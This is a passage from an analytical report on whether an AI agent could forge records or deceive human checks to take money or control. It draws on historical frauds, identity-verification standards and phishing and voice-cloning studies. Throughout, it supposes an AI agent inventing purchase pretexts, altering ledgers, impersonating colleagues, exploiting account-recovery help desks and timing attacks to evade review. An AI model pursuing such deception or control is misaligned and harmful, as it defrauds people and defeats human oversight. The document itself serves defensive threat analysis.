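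Disrupting the system was much easier than falsifying its records. About 60 hostile computers could prevent 1,000 libraries from holding polls by wasting their computers' time. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, 2005) later described defences against this.

An archive is also unusually easy to protect, because its contents should never change. A bank can't wait three months to accept a payment, so it would need some other safeguard for today's transactions. It could still use this kind of slow voting to protect last month's closing balances, which would give investigators a reliable starting point after an attack.

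### Proving when a record existed

A forger may leave the existing records alone and add a new document with an old date. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed a way to expose this. A customer sends a timestamping service only a document's hash, so the document stays private. The service returns a signed certificate containing the hash, the time and details from the previous customer's certificate, so the certificates form a chain. To back-date a document, a forger would have to fit it into a chain whose later certificates other people already hold.

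Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that a dishonest service had one trick left, which was to fabricate a chain long enough to exhaust anyone who checks it. Publishing part of the chain makes this much harder. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and a hash from its chain appears in the *New York Times*. A forger would have to alter newspapers that are already in homes and libraries.

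In a follow-up paper, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) state that to prove a document existed before a certain moment, someone must use it to cause an event that other people can observe. This general principle also explains why a voter's paper ballot has to exist before anyone tampers with the count.

### Consistent records of a false event

These comparisons can show that records agree, or that nobody has changed them since a certain date, but not that the original entry was honest. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless reading, their method can only ensure that every computer uses the same one. For an important measurement, they recommend several separate sensors, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

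The other methods share this limit. Paper ballots show how people voted, but not whether somebody paid them to vote that way. LOCKSS libraries would preserve a fraudulent article if that was what the publisher first posted. A timestamp on a false invoice proves only that the invoice is as old as it appears.

If an AI purchasing system invents a pretext for buying servers, even a physical count wouldn't expose the lie, because staff would find the servers where they are listed. The lie is about what the servers are for, so the company can test it only if someone who doesn't rely on the AI checks what the servers are running.

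## What happened when records were falsified

In the November 2020 presidential election, officials in Antrim County, Michigan, published computer totals that put Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump by 3,260 votes. Trump had actually won the strongly Republican county by 3,788. Antrim votes on paper, so officials could find and correct the error. In four other well-known cases, false orders or records misled banks, auditors or courts for periods ranging from two days to two decades. The cases differ in what was false, what other record existed, who compared the two, how long that took and how much the victims got back.

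### A vote count corrected from paper

J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, investigated the Antrim error for the state and published his analysis in 2021. The county had changed the ballot design in some townships in October but had not updated every scanner. The scanners still counted correctly and printed correct totals on paper tapes. But the county's central software was set up for a different design, so it gave some votes to the wrong candidates when it read the scanners' memory cards.

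People noticed the error the next morning because the result was implausible. Officials went back to the printed tapes and published new figures on 5 November. Those put Trump ahead but still contained mistakes, which the county fixed to reach a final count of 9,748 votes for Trump and 5,960 for Biden. In December, officials hand-counted the presidential votes on every ballot and found 9,759 for Trump and 5,959 for Biden. The hand count changed the margin by 12 votes, compared with about 7,000 for the original error.

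Antrim is good evidence for independent records, but it was an easy test because nobody was trying to hide the error and officials already had a duty to check the count. A smaller error in an evenly divided county might have gone unnoticed until the official check. Even after the hand count of the paper ballots, some of Trump's supporters still believed a private firm's claim that the machines had been designed to produce errors.

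### Orders to pay $951 million

In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent forged payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which holds most of the country's foreign reserves. The orders, for about $951 million in total, went through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. The New York Fed's ledger correctly recorded every payment it made. Because the hackers forged the orders rather than the ledger, the case is mainly evidence about how well payment orders are checked.

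The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role* quotes a letter in which the New York Fed explained its actions to Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress. The Fed received 35 orders, carried out five and held back 30. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), which opened a lawsuit against the Philippine bank that received most of the money, puts the number of orders at 36, but says the hackers left one out when they re-sent a faulty batch, so the Fed could have processed only 35.

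| Amount | What happened to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| $850 million | The New York Fed never paid it | A sanctions filter flagged several orders, and staff then judged the activity suspicious |
| $20 million | A Sri Lankan bank returned it | Staff noticed a misspelt name and an unusually large sum |
| $81 million | It reached four accounts at a Philippine bank | No check stopped it in time |

A sanctions check saved 89% of the money, largely by chance. Das and Spicer, who examined the theft for Reuters, report that the hackers were sending money to a bank branch with "Jupiter" in its address. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran, and the match prompted the Fed to examine the orders more closely. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the orders called it a "total fluke". In its letter, the Fed explains that it screens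 payments to avoid sending dollars to anyone under sanctions, not to protect customers from theft.

Luck was only part of the reason the flagged orders were stopped, since an employee still had to review them and notice that something was wrong. The filter was also less reliable than the outcome suggests, because the four payments that reached the Philippines contained the word Jupiter too. In its letter, the Fed says only that certain earlier payments had been screened and cleared before the others were flagged.

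The New York Fed could have caught the orders without relying on luck. According to Das and Spicer, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 instructions over the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and none were for payments to individuals. Then 35 arrived in about four hours, most of them for payments to individuals. Credit card companies look for unusual patterns as payments happen, but the New York Fed typically checked for them the next day.

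The hackers had obtained a SWIFT operator's credentials, so authentication failed at the start. Bangladesh Bank should still have learned of the theft from the Fed, which issues a notice after every payment and expects the account holder to review it. But the Fed relied almost entirely on SWIFT to reach the bank, and the hackers had disabled the printer that printed the bank's SWIFT messages. Staff in Dhaka took this for an ordinary fault. They first saw the fraudulent payments at about 12.30 p.m. on Saturday, roughly 40 hours after the first order.

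Neither the Fed nor Bangladesh Bank managed to check the orders with the other through a separate channel. The Fed queried 12 of the orders on Thursday evening, when it was nearly 4 a.m. in Dhaka and the Bangladeshi weekend was starting, and it never tried another channel. On Saturday, Bangladesh Bank's staff emailed, telephoned and faxed the Fed using details from the Fed's website, but those contacts were for weekdays only. Four days passed between the first order and the Fed's message that it had alerted the other banks. The Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders.

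A last chance to save the money came in the Philippines. The New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023) sets out Bangladesh Bank's allegations without deciding whether they are true. Bangladesh Bank alleges that the receiving bank, RCBC, placed a hold on the accounts on the Friday evening, and that its managers lifted it about 45 minutes later. Bangladesh Bank then sent messages asking RCBC to stop the payments. RCBC did not see them until Tuesday morning, after a holiday weekend, because someone had signed its server out of SWIFT. It then let about $58.2 million leave the accounts. RCBC denies joining any conspiracy. If the allegations are accurate, more than two-thirds of the $81 million was still in the accounts when the messages arrived.

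The Philippine government recovered about $15 million from a casino owner and returned it, according to a report in Bangla by bdnews24.com (2026). The other $66.4 million is still missing. Lawsuits have produced rulings but no more money that the public account shows:

- In February 2024 a New York appeals court kept Bangladesh Bank's case in New York, according to The Business Standard's *NY Supreme Court rules in favour of BB in $81m theft case*.
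- In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, as bdnews24.com's *Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC* (2025) reports.
- On 25 November 2026 Bangladeshi police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time.

The banks' alarm faded much sooner. In August 2016, six months after the theft, Reuters' *NY Fed and Bangladesh's Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016) reported that the two banks had agreed to withdraw extra payment checks they had introduced in response.

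### Confirmations of money that did not exist

Unlike the hackers in Dhaka, who stole real money, Wirecard, a German payments company, reported money it did not have. It had claimed that a trustee was holding €1.9 billion for it in escrow. On 22 June 2020 it announced that this money was missing, according to the *Fast track peer review report* by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator. Wirecard became insolvent the same month.

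Wirecard attributed most of its profit to a few subsidiaries whose partner firms processed card payments for customers that Wirecard had referred to them. The partners supposedly paid much of what they owed into the escrow accounts. After the *Financial Times* questioned whether this business was real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes how Wirecard accounted for the money:

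1. Each quarter, the trustee confirmed the balance of the escrow accounts in writing.
2. Wirecard entered that balance in its books as a single sum, without tracking individual payments.
3. The trustee also confirmed the balance to Wirecard's auditor, EY.

KPMG found no discrepancy between Wirecard's books and the trustee's confirmations, but this didn't verify the figures, because Wirecard had copied them from the same trustee. The independent record would have been the ledger of the bank that supposedly held the accounts. KPMG asked for that bank's statements for 2016 to 2018 but never received them, because the trustee had ended its contract in late 2019 and reportedly no longer answered requests. The trustee was the only source of evidence for about €1 billion of payments. KPMG could trace another €85 million through bank statements, but those came from Wirecard's own bank.

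A new trustee then supposedly moved the money to two other banks. KPMG saw electronic copies of account statements that did not mention Wirecard. It also saw scans of bank letters that did mention Wirecard, but these came from EY, not the banks. An employee at a branch of one bank told KPMG's investigators in person that the money belonged to Wirecard. KPMG wanted confirmation directly from the department that handles such enquiries at each bank, but did not get it in time because of the pandemic. In April 2020 it reported that it could not determine whether the disputed revenues existed.

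In another test, KPMG compared more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 with the partners' statements. The totals differed by at most 0.017%, though KPMG warned that the work was unfinished. The close agreement meant little because Wirecard and its partners had supplied both sets of records. Such agreement would have been impressive between parties with opposed interests.

Wirecard exploited KPMG's caution. *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), which Wirecard published on 3 May, described the revenues as verified to the standard of an annual audit. That account was discredited in June, when two Philippine banks named in the documents said that the documents were spurious and that Wirecard was not their customer. According to BTW Media, Wirecard disclosed on 18 June that EY could not find enough evidence for the €1.9 billion, and four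 days later its board said that the money probably did not exist.

A Munich court later declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void because they materially overstated its assets. It did not need to decide whether anyone had forged particular bank confirmations. But according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), the former head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, admitted forging papers in early 2020 about a €50 million payment that KPMG was asking about, though he denied involvement in the wider fraud. Asking a company for a missing document gives a forger there the chance to produce one, which is why KPMG wanted answers from the banks themselves.

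### Policyholders who did not exist

Auditors had met this problem before computers were common. Equity Funding Corporation of America, based in Los Angeles, sold life insurance together with shares in investment funds. By early 1973 it had about 97,000 life insurance policies on its books, and its staff had invented more than half of them. It sold many of the invented policies to other insurers, which paid cash upfront for the premiums that customers would supposedly pay later. Because these customers did not exist, Equity Funding had to pay the premiums itself, and it invented more policies to raise the money.

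When auditors picked a sample of policies and asked for the files, employees stayed late to forge them. The auditors then compared the computer records with the forged files and found that they matched. The files were not independent, because the same company had made both sets of records and had forged the files after learning which ones the auditors wanted. Election auditors avoid this problem when voters mark the ballots before anyone chooses a sample.

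A false insurance policy is harder to notice than a missing one. If an insurer deletes a real customer's policy, the customer has a copy and a reason to complain, but if it invents a customer, there is no one to complain. The other insurers stood to lose money, but they received their premiums on time and had little reason to check whether the customers existed. An auditor could have discovered the fraud by tracing a random sample of policyholders without the company's help.

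An insider exposed the fraud, as the US Supreme Court recounted in its 1983 judgment in *Dirks v. SEC*. On 6 March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding, told Raymond Dirks, a financial analyst in New York, about the fraud and said that regulators had failed to act on similar charges from other employees. Dirks went to Los Angeles, where senior managers denied the fraud but some of their staff confirmed it. As he discussed his findings with investors, the share price fell from $26 to less than $15 in two weeks. The New York Stock Exchange halted trading on 27 March, and California's insurance officials then impounded the company's records and found evidence of the fraud.

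Equity Funding entered bankruptcy in April and emerged three years later under another name. Correcting its books could not return what shareholders had paid for business that did not exist. Prosecutors charged 22 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had received allegations about the company's accounting as early as 1971. It later censured Dirks for telling investors about the fraud before it became public, but the Supreme Court overturned the censure.

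### A computer believed over its users

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu. Errors in Horizon, not theft, made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office blamed the *sub-postmasters* who ran them, mostly self-employed shopkeepers with a post office counter. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015.

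Sub-postmasters regularly compared Horizon's figures with their own counts of the cash and stock in their branches. The two often differed, but the Post Office generally assumed that Horizon was right and that the sub-postmaster had lost or stolen the money.

The rules gave the sub-postmaster's count much less weight than the computer's:

- **Contract.** The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make good the shortfalls from their own money. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a sub-postmaster who wanted to keep trading had to accept it.
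- **Law.** From 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.
- **Access.** Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and a log of known errors, which a sub-postmaster would have needed to produce such evidence.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls in his branch's accounts. In 2007 a High Court judge ordered him to pay about £26,000. The judge treated the accounts Castleton had signed as binding unless he could prove them wrong. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 then bankrupted him.

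A single unexplained shortfall looked like theft or poor bookkeeping by the sub-postmaster, but hundreds of similar cases in different places were evidence of a fault in the computer system, Horizon. In a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more with a single law in 2024.

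The public inquiry into the scandal published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. The same day, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised and admitted that the Post Office had not listened to postmasters (Post Office, 2025).

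Compensation has come late. According to Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, 9,100 people have received a total of over £1.2 billion, or about £130,000 each. The inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* says the rest of the inquiry's report could not appear before September 2026, and the police were waiting for it before recommending charges.

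### Having a second record and consulting it

Someone held evidence against the false record in all five cases, usually long before anyone in authority acted on it.

| Case | What was false | Evidence against it | Who finally used that evidence | Time taken | What the victims got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antrim County | The county's vote totals | Printed tapes and paper ballots | County and state officials | About a day to notice | The correct result |
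| Bangladesh Bank | Payment orders | The Fed's messages about them | Bangladesh Bank's staff | About 40 hours | $20 million of $101 million at first, about $15 million later |
| Wirecard | Confirmations of escrow balances | The named banks' own ledgers | EY and the banks | At least two and a half years | No part of the €1.9 billion, which did not exist |
| Equity Funding | Insurance policies and their files | What employees knew | A former officer, an analyst and state officials | Several years | Only what remained of the real business |
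| Horizon | Branch balances | Cash counts and Fujitsu's error log | Sub-postmasters and the High Court | About 20 years | Over £1.2 billion in compensation |

How long discovery took depended little on the number of records and more on whether someone independent of the forger fetched the second record from its source. Wirecard's auditors had contracts, statements, letters and minutes, while Antrim's officials needed only the tapes and ballots. EY could have asked the named banks for direct confirmation years earlier. Bangladesh Bank's staff could have telephoned New York on Friday morning, when the printer produced nothing, although they would have needed a phone number that someone there would answer.

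The type of falsehood also mattered. If a forger takes money from an account, the owner has a reason to check and a record to check against, but the owners of invented assets are the forgers themselves. This qualifies the idea that every bank balance has a debtor who will object to a false increase. The Philippine banks did object to Wirecard's claim, but only after somebody showed it to them.

Horizon is the most troubling case for anyone who relies on independent records. Sub-postmasters noticed their losses at once, complained repeatedly and were right. They still lost their disputes because contracts and courts had settled in advance which record would be accepted. A capable AI agent that altered a trusted central ledger might benefit from the same deference without having to deceive each victim. It would be less likely to benefit if its victims were large banks with their own lawyers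 and ledgers.

Officials also acted against the people who raised doubts. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists. Its American counterpart censured Dirks. In both cases the outsiders had better evidence than the company, but the company had audited accounts.

The cases give the argument from records some support. None of the forgers gained lasting title to land, companies or bank deposits by changing an entry. The Bangladesh thieves kept what they took only after it had left the banking system through casinos, where bank ledgers could no longer be used to recover it. Executives at Wirecard and Equity Funding used fraud to keep control of large companies for years, but they already held those positions and lost them once outsiders checked the claims.

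### Cases missing from the sample

These five cases cannot show how often people detect false records. Court judgments and audit reports include only the forgeries that someone discovered, so every known case ends in detection.

Publicly known cases are also biased in the other direction, because a bank that spots a false entry the same afternoon has little reason to publicise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff quietly stop 60 of 100 attempted forgeries, 10 become public scandals after several years, and 30 are never found. Someone who studied only the scandals would think that forgers usually succeed for years and are then exposed, when that happened in only 10 of the 100 cases.

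*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its former clients had to find new auditors and faced unusual scrutiny. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud found among them would indicate how much normally stays hidden. The estimate covers misconduct by large American companies, much of it subtler than an invented bank balance, so it's at best a rough guide to how often a forged ledger would go undetected.

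The forgers in these cases were also all human, and some were careless. The Bangladesh hackers left routing details out of nearly all their orders, forgot to resend one, and misspelt "Foundation" in the payment to Sri Lanka. A capable AI agent would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the $20 million recovered because of a spelling error is weak evidence of what a bank would recover from an AI thief. Better defences could offset this. Software that compared each day's orders with the customer's usual pattern would have flagged the Bangladesh payments even if the hackers had spelt everything correctly.

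Human forgers need help from other people, who may talk. Equity Funding's managers relied on many employees to create files, and one former officer who talked was enough to bring the company down. An AI agent that could produce the files by itself would avoid that risk. It might still need people to open accounts or collect cash, as the Bangladesh hackers did. Most of those named in the lawsuit over that theft are bankers and casino operators who allegedly handled the money.

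## Whether AI deception defeats the human checks

One answered phone call might have saved most of the money that Bangladesh's central bank lost in 2016. Such a call is an out-of-band check. Many firms also use dual control, which requires a second person to approve large payments. Both checks rely on people knowing whom they are dealing with. AI systems can now copy a colleague's voice, face and writing style, so an employee might follow the rules and still approve an impostor's request.

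Benda (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee for the American Bankers Association, said that seeing or hearing someone no longer proves who they are. Some checks, however, never depended on seeing or hearing the person.

### Checks that resist imitation

Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a service may not identify users by their voices at all. A face or fingerprint isn't enough by itself, partly because neither is a secret, and anyone can photograph a face. Face and fingerprint systems may mistake one person for another at most once in 10,000 comparisons. But testers measure that rate with strangers who aren't trying to imitate the user, so it is a poor guide to how often a deliberate fake would succeed.

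A *passkey* avoids the problem by replacing the password with a private key. It works as follows:

1. When a customer sets up a passkey with her bank, her phone creates a private key for that bank's web address and gives the bank the matching public key.
2. At each login, the bank sends a random number, and her browser tells the phone which address it is connected to.
3. She unlocks the key with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs the number with it.
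4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

If an email lures a bank customer who uses a passkey to a perfect copy of the bank's website, she can't log in there even if she is fooled, because the copy has a different address and her phone holds no key for it. NIST calls this property phishing resistance and defines it as protection that doesn't rely on the user's vigilance. A code that she types in doesn't have this property. Imitating a person or website more convincingly doesn't help an AI agent against a passkey, since the phone checks the address and not a voice or writing style.

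A passkey shows only that the customer's device took part in a login, not that she understood why. If an impostor persuades her to log in to the genuine site and send the money herself, the passkey works as designed. Benda says bank employees sometimes meet customers whom fraudsters have coached to lie about a payment or to distrust the employee trying to help. Malicious software on a computer can also use a key without the owner's knowledge, so NIST recommends hardware that needs a physical action, such as pressing a button. Many passkeys synchronise between devices through a cloud account, and an intruder in that account might copy them. For its highest level of security, NIST requires keys that nobody can copy off the device.

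A call-back to a number already on file works because the person checking chooses where the call goes. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, banks have spent years teaching customers to hang up on anyone claiming to be their bank and dial the number on their card. An incoming call proves little about who is calling, and Benda cites two large banks that found 40% of calls apparently coming from their own numbers were fake. Faking the number on an incoming call does not change where an outgoing call connects.

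Call-backs fail if an intruder has changed the number on file or persuaded a mobile operator to redirect it. Because of such risks, NIST restricts sending login codes over the telephone network. A service that uses such codes must offer users an alternative, warn them of the danger and plan for when NIST no longer accepts them.

Using more channels doesn't help if an impostor supplies all of them. Benda describes frauds that begin with an advertisement and continue through texts, a video call and a false website. Each seems to confirm the others, but one criminal group controls them all, so for the person checking they amount to a single record. At least one check has to go through a channel that the person chose without the requester's help.

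Meeting in person is the hardest check for an AI to pass. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, which covers how services enrol new users, recommends on-site identity checks with staff present, and training staff to notice signs of coercion, among its defences against social engineering. An AI can't use a deepfake (a video or recording in which AI imitates a real person) to impersonate someone in person at a bank branch. A human ally of the kind Karnofsky imagines could go there for the AI, and might bring genuine documents. The main drawback of meetings is that they are slow. Solicitors could meet before a house sale, but banks could not arrange a meeting for every CHAPS payment.

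### Lost phones, help desks and emergencies

NIST calls the replacement of lost login devices "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms". When a customer has lost her phone, neither she nor an impostor can produce the passkey stored on it, so her bank has to tell them apart some other way. NIST says that organisations adopt cheaper and often less secure methods because call centres are expensive, and that staff who help with recovery are exposed to social engineering.

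Most people who call a help desk really have lost access to their accounts, so an employee who turns away every doubtful caller will lock out many honest customers. This puts pressure on employees to help, which would benefit an AI agent with a convincing voice and some of a customer's personal details.

To recover an account that normally needs two kinds of evidence, NIST requires the user to do one of three things:

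- supply two recovery codes obtained by different methods, such as one printed in advance and one sent to an address on file;
- supply one code and log in with another device or password already linked to the account;
- repeat the identity check from when the account was opened.

Under these rules, the decision doesn't depend on an employee's impression of the caller. However, NIST lets an organisation use its own method, such as a conversation with an employee, provided it analyses the risk and documents the choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an impostor has one chance in a million of defeating the passkey and one in 100 of persuading the help desk. The impostor will try the help desk, so the account is only as safe as the help desk's check.

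Organisations can make account recovery safer by warning the account holder. NIST requires services to send a notice after every recovery and to support at least two addresses for these notices. The warning helps most if the bank also delays large payments from a newly recovered account, so that the customer has time to read it.

Emergency exceptions weaken dual control in a similar way. If a company lets a senior manager skip the second approval when time is short, an impostor only has to imitate that manager and invent an emergency. Benda lists urgency and secrecy among the usual tools of fraud, and both discourage an employee from calling anyone. Some emergencies are real, so banning exceptions would do some harm. A company could instead limit how much one person may release, or keep a deputy available to give the second approval.

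### Experiments on phishing and voices

A small experiment in 2024 suggested that AI could already write deceptive emails as well as people can. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports how often 101 participants clicked a link. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its target.

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
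|---|---|
| Control group | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The original paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), predicted that language models would soon deceive people better than human experts if progress continued.

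In a later and much larger field experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested, on 7,700 participants, emails that an AI had personalised with information from the web. The personalised emails had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to Phishing Tackle, a company that sells security training. Fraudsters once had to save such tailoring for valuable targets, but at that price an AI agent could afford to tailor an email to every employee of a large company. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to contain intruders accordingly.

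In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested how much personal detail matters by asking 180 working adults in the United States to judge emails written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The least personal emails mentioned only the participant's workplace. The second level added a name and job title, the third added the participant's responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project. The researchers compared these levels with one another and did not include emails written by people.

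Each additional level of detail raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled between the least and most detailed emails. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level. Participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when an email seemed the wrong way to make that request. The study measured what people said they would do, and they knew every email was fake, so it can't predict how many would click at work.

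As the emails became more personal, participants who did not want to open the link reported them less often and deleted them more often. For defenders, this is the more important result, because an employee who deletes a false request protects herself but doesn't warn the colleague who receives the next one.

People also struggle to tell AI voices from human ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), at least 20 participants listened to scam calls and identified the type of voice correctly 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Many took breathing and hesitation as signs of a person and a flat, flawless delivery as a sign of AI, although the AI recordings included deliberate hesitations. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone would have obeyed the caller, and correctly identifying a voice as human would not show that the caller was honest.

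For a payment check, it matters more whether an employee would mistake an AI for a particular colleague. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which listeners thought a cloned voice belonged to the real person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. These figures are strong evidence against approving a payment because the caller sounds like a colleague, but they don't measure how well hanging up and calling back works.

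The experiments may understate what a capable AI agent could do, because they used single messages or recordings. An agent could answer objections and build trust over weeks, and Benda says AI already lets criminal groups keep up many false relationships at once. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since. But click rates could greatly overstate how often finance staff would approve a false payment. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending £1 million, and an accountant has procedures to follow and may lose her job for ignoring them.

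### Deceiving one person or several

A click rate measures how often one attempt fools one person. Whether the agent succeeds also depends on how many people it must fool. It may need to fool only one careless employee out of hundreds to get into a company's network, but it must fool every required approver to make a payment under dual control.

The table uses the 54% rate from the 2024 experiment only as an illustration. "Same story" means that all the approvers hear the same pretext. That case assumes that half of all pretexts fool each approver 90% of the time and the rest 18% of the time, which also averages 54%.

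| People approached | At least one is fooled (independent) | All are fooled (independent) | All are fooled (same story) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 79% | 29% | 42% |
| 4 | 96% | 9% | 33% |

An attacker can easily get into a large organisation by phishing, but stealing from it can still be hard, provided its approvers judge requests independently. If they all hear the same convincing story, four approvers give little more protection than two.

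Approvers may depend on one another even more than the table assumes. An employee who believes a false request can recommend it to the second approver in her own voice and from her own phone, so she will pass any identity check. The second approver would do better to contact the person who supposedly made the request, using contact details from a separate source. The experiments described here tested people one at a time, so they can't show how much protection a second approver gives in practice.

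Even a low success rate could be profitable for a thief. If an agent approached 10,000 companies, each with four independent approvers, and deceived all four at 8.5% of them, it would receive about 850 payments, before any reversals. If staff reported just 1% of the 9,150 failed attempts, banks and police would receive about 90 warnings. As with forged accounts, those warnings would be a much greater threat to an agent that wanted lasting control than to one that had already moved the money.

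### The Arup video call

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25 million to fraudsters. According to Hong Kong police, the employee had received a message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about making a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud but was convinced by a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and learned of the fraud only after contacting head office.

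The fraudsters sent the message and arranged the video call that followed, so the employee had only one source, even though the call used a different channel and looked like an out-of-band check. The familiar faces on the call, which looked like several witnesses, came from that same source. A call to head office on a known number would probably have stopped the payments, since contact with head office eventually exposed the fraud.

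The Arup case is good evidence that a video call can fail as proof of identity, even for someone who is already suspicious. It is weaker evidence about dual control, because the public account doesn't establish whether a second person had to approve the transfers. It also involved human criminals using AI to make false images, not an AI agent choosing its own victim. Deepfakes have become easier to use since then. Benda reports an FBI warning that fraudsters may use AI video to impersonate executives or officials in live conversations.

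### Altered approvals in India

Attackers don't have to imitate anyone if they can change the records that approvers consult. A warning of 20 November 2026 in *Advisories*, the bulletins of the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, describes unauthorised payments at companies outside the financial sector. Some support government-linked payments, and others pay suppliers or business partners. Attackers altered business records, or the settings that determine who approves what, and then sent payments through the normal process.

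In such a case, an approver who checks a payment against the company's supplier file will find that they match, because the attacker changed the file. Two approvers who consult the same file will both be wrong. CERT-In attributes the incidents partly to gaps in independent verification, reconciliation and the review of changes to records. It advises companies to verify the underlying records and the authority for a payment as well as the payment request. For example, before a company changes a supplier's bank details, an employee could call the supplier on a number from an old paper contract.

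CERT-In's warning doesn't establish that AI deceived the approvers. It reports the payment fraud and attackers' use of AI tools to break into systems as findings from separate investigations. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) links the two in its headline, but its text also calls the investigations separate. The article notes that CERT-In did not disclose how much money the companies lost or who took it.

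Other Indian warnings connect AI with theft more directly. The Hacker News quotes an earlier CERT-In warning about a campaign against Indian financial firms that used AI tools to cut the time between entering a system and doing the final damage from days to a few hours. Another Indian agency reported unauthorised transfers worth tens of millions of rupees. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays, and returned to some firms that had not fully fixed their weaknesses.

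These attacks strain human checks by being fast rather than persuasive. If an attack takes four hours on a Saturday, a manager who reviews payments on Monday morning will find an accurate record, but the money will already be gone. Firms that can't staff a weekend review could hold unusual payments until Monday.

### AI agents with the customer's login

Mills (2026) says in *Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October, that major American banks had also detected outside AI agents, which the banks had not authorised, in customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their usernames and passwords. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so an agent could break the bank's rules while having the account holder's permission.

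Mills's unnamed sources said banks had tracked agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity. One executive said it was hard to know whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access by itself.

None of this establishes theft, since Mills reports no stolen sum and names no victim. An agent that seems to act by itself may have misunderstood its instructions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. The report is much better evidence that banks can't reliably identify who is using an account than that agents have stolen money.

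Stronger logins would solve only part of this problem. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, told a conference that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would be able to tell the agents' activity from his own. American Banker explains that software using a customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer. A passkey could stop an impostor's website from capturing the login, but it would not stop a customer from logging in and then letting an agent take over.

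Another speaker at the conference, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant, said a bank needs to confirm the customer's identity, the agent's identity, the agent's permission to act and the customer's intention. The customer's intention is the hardest to confirm, because a deceived customer may sincerely approve a payment that serves the agent's purposes.

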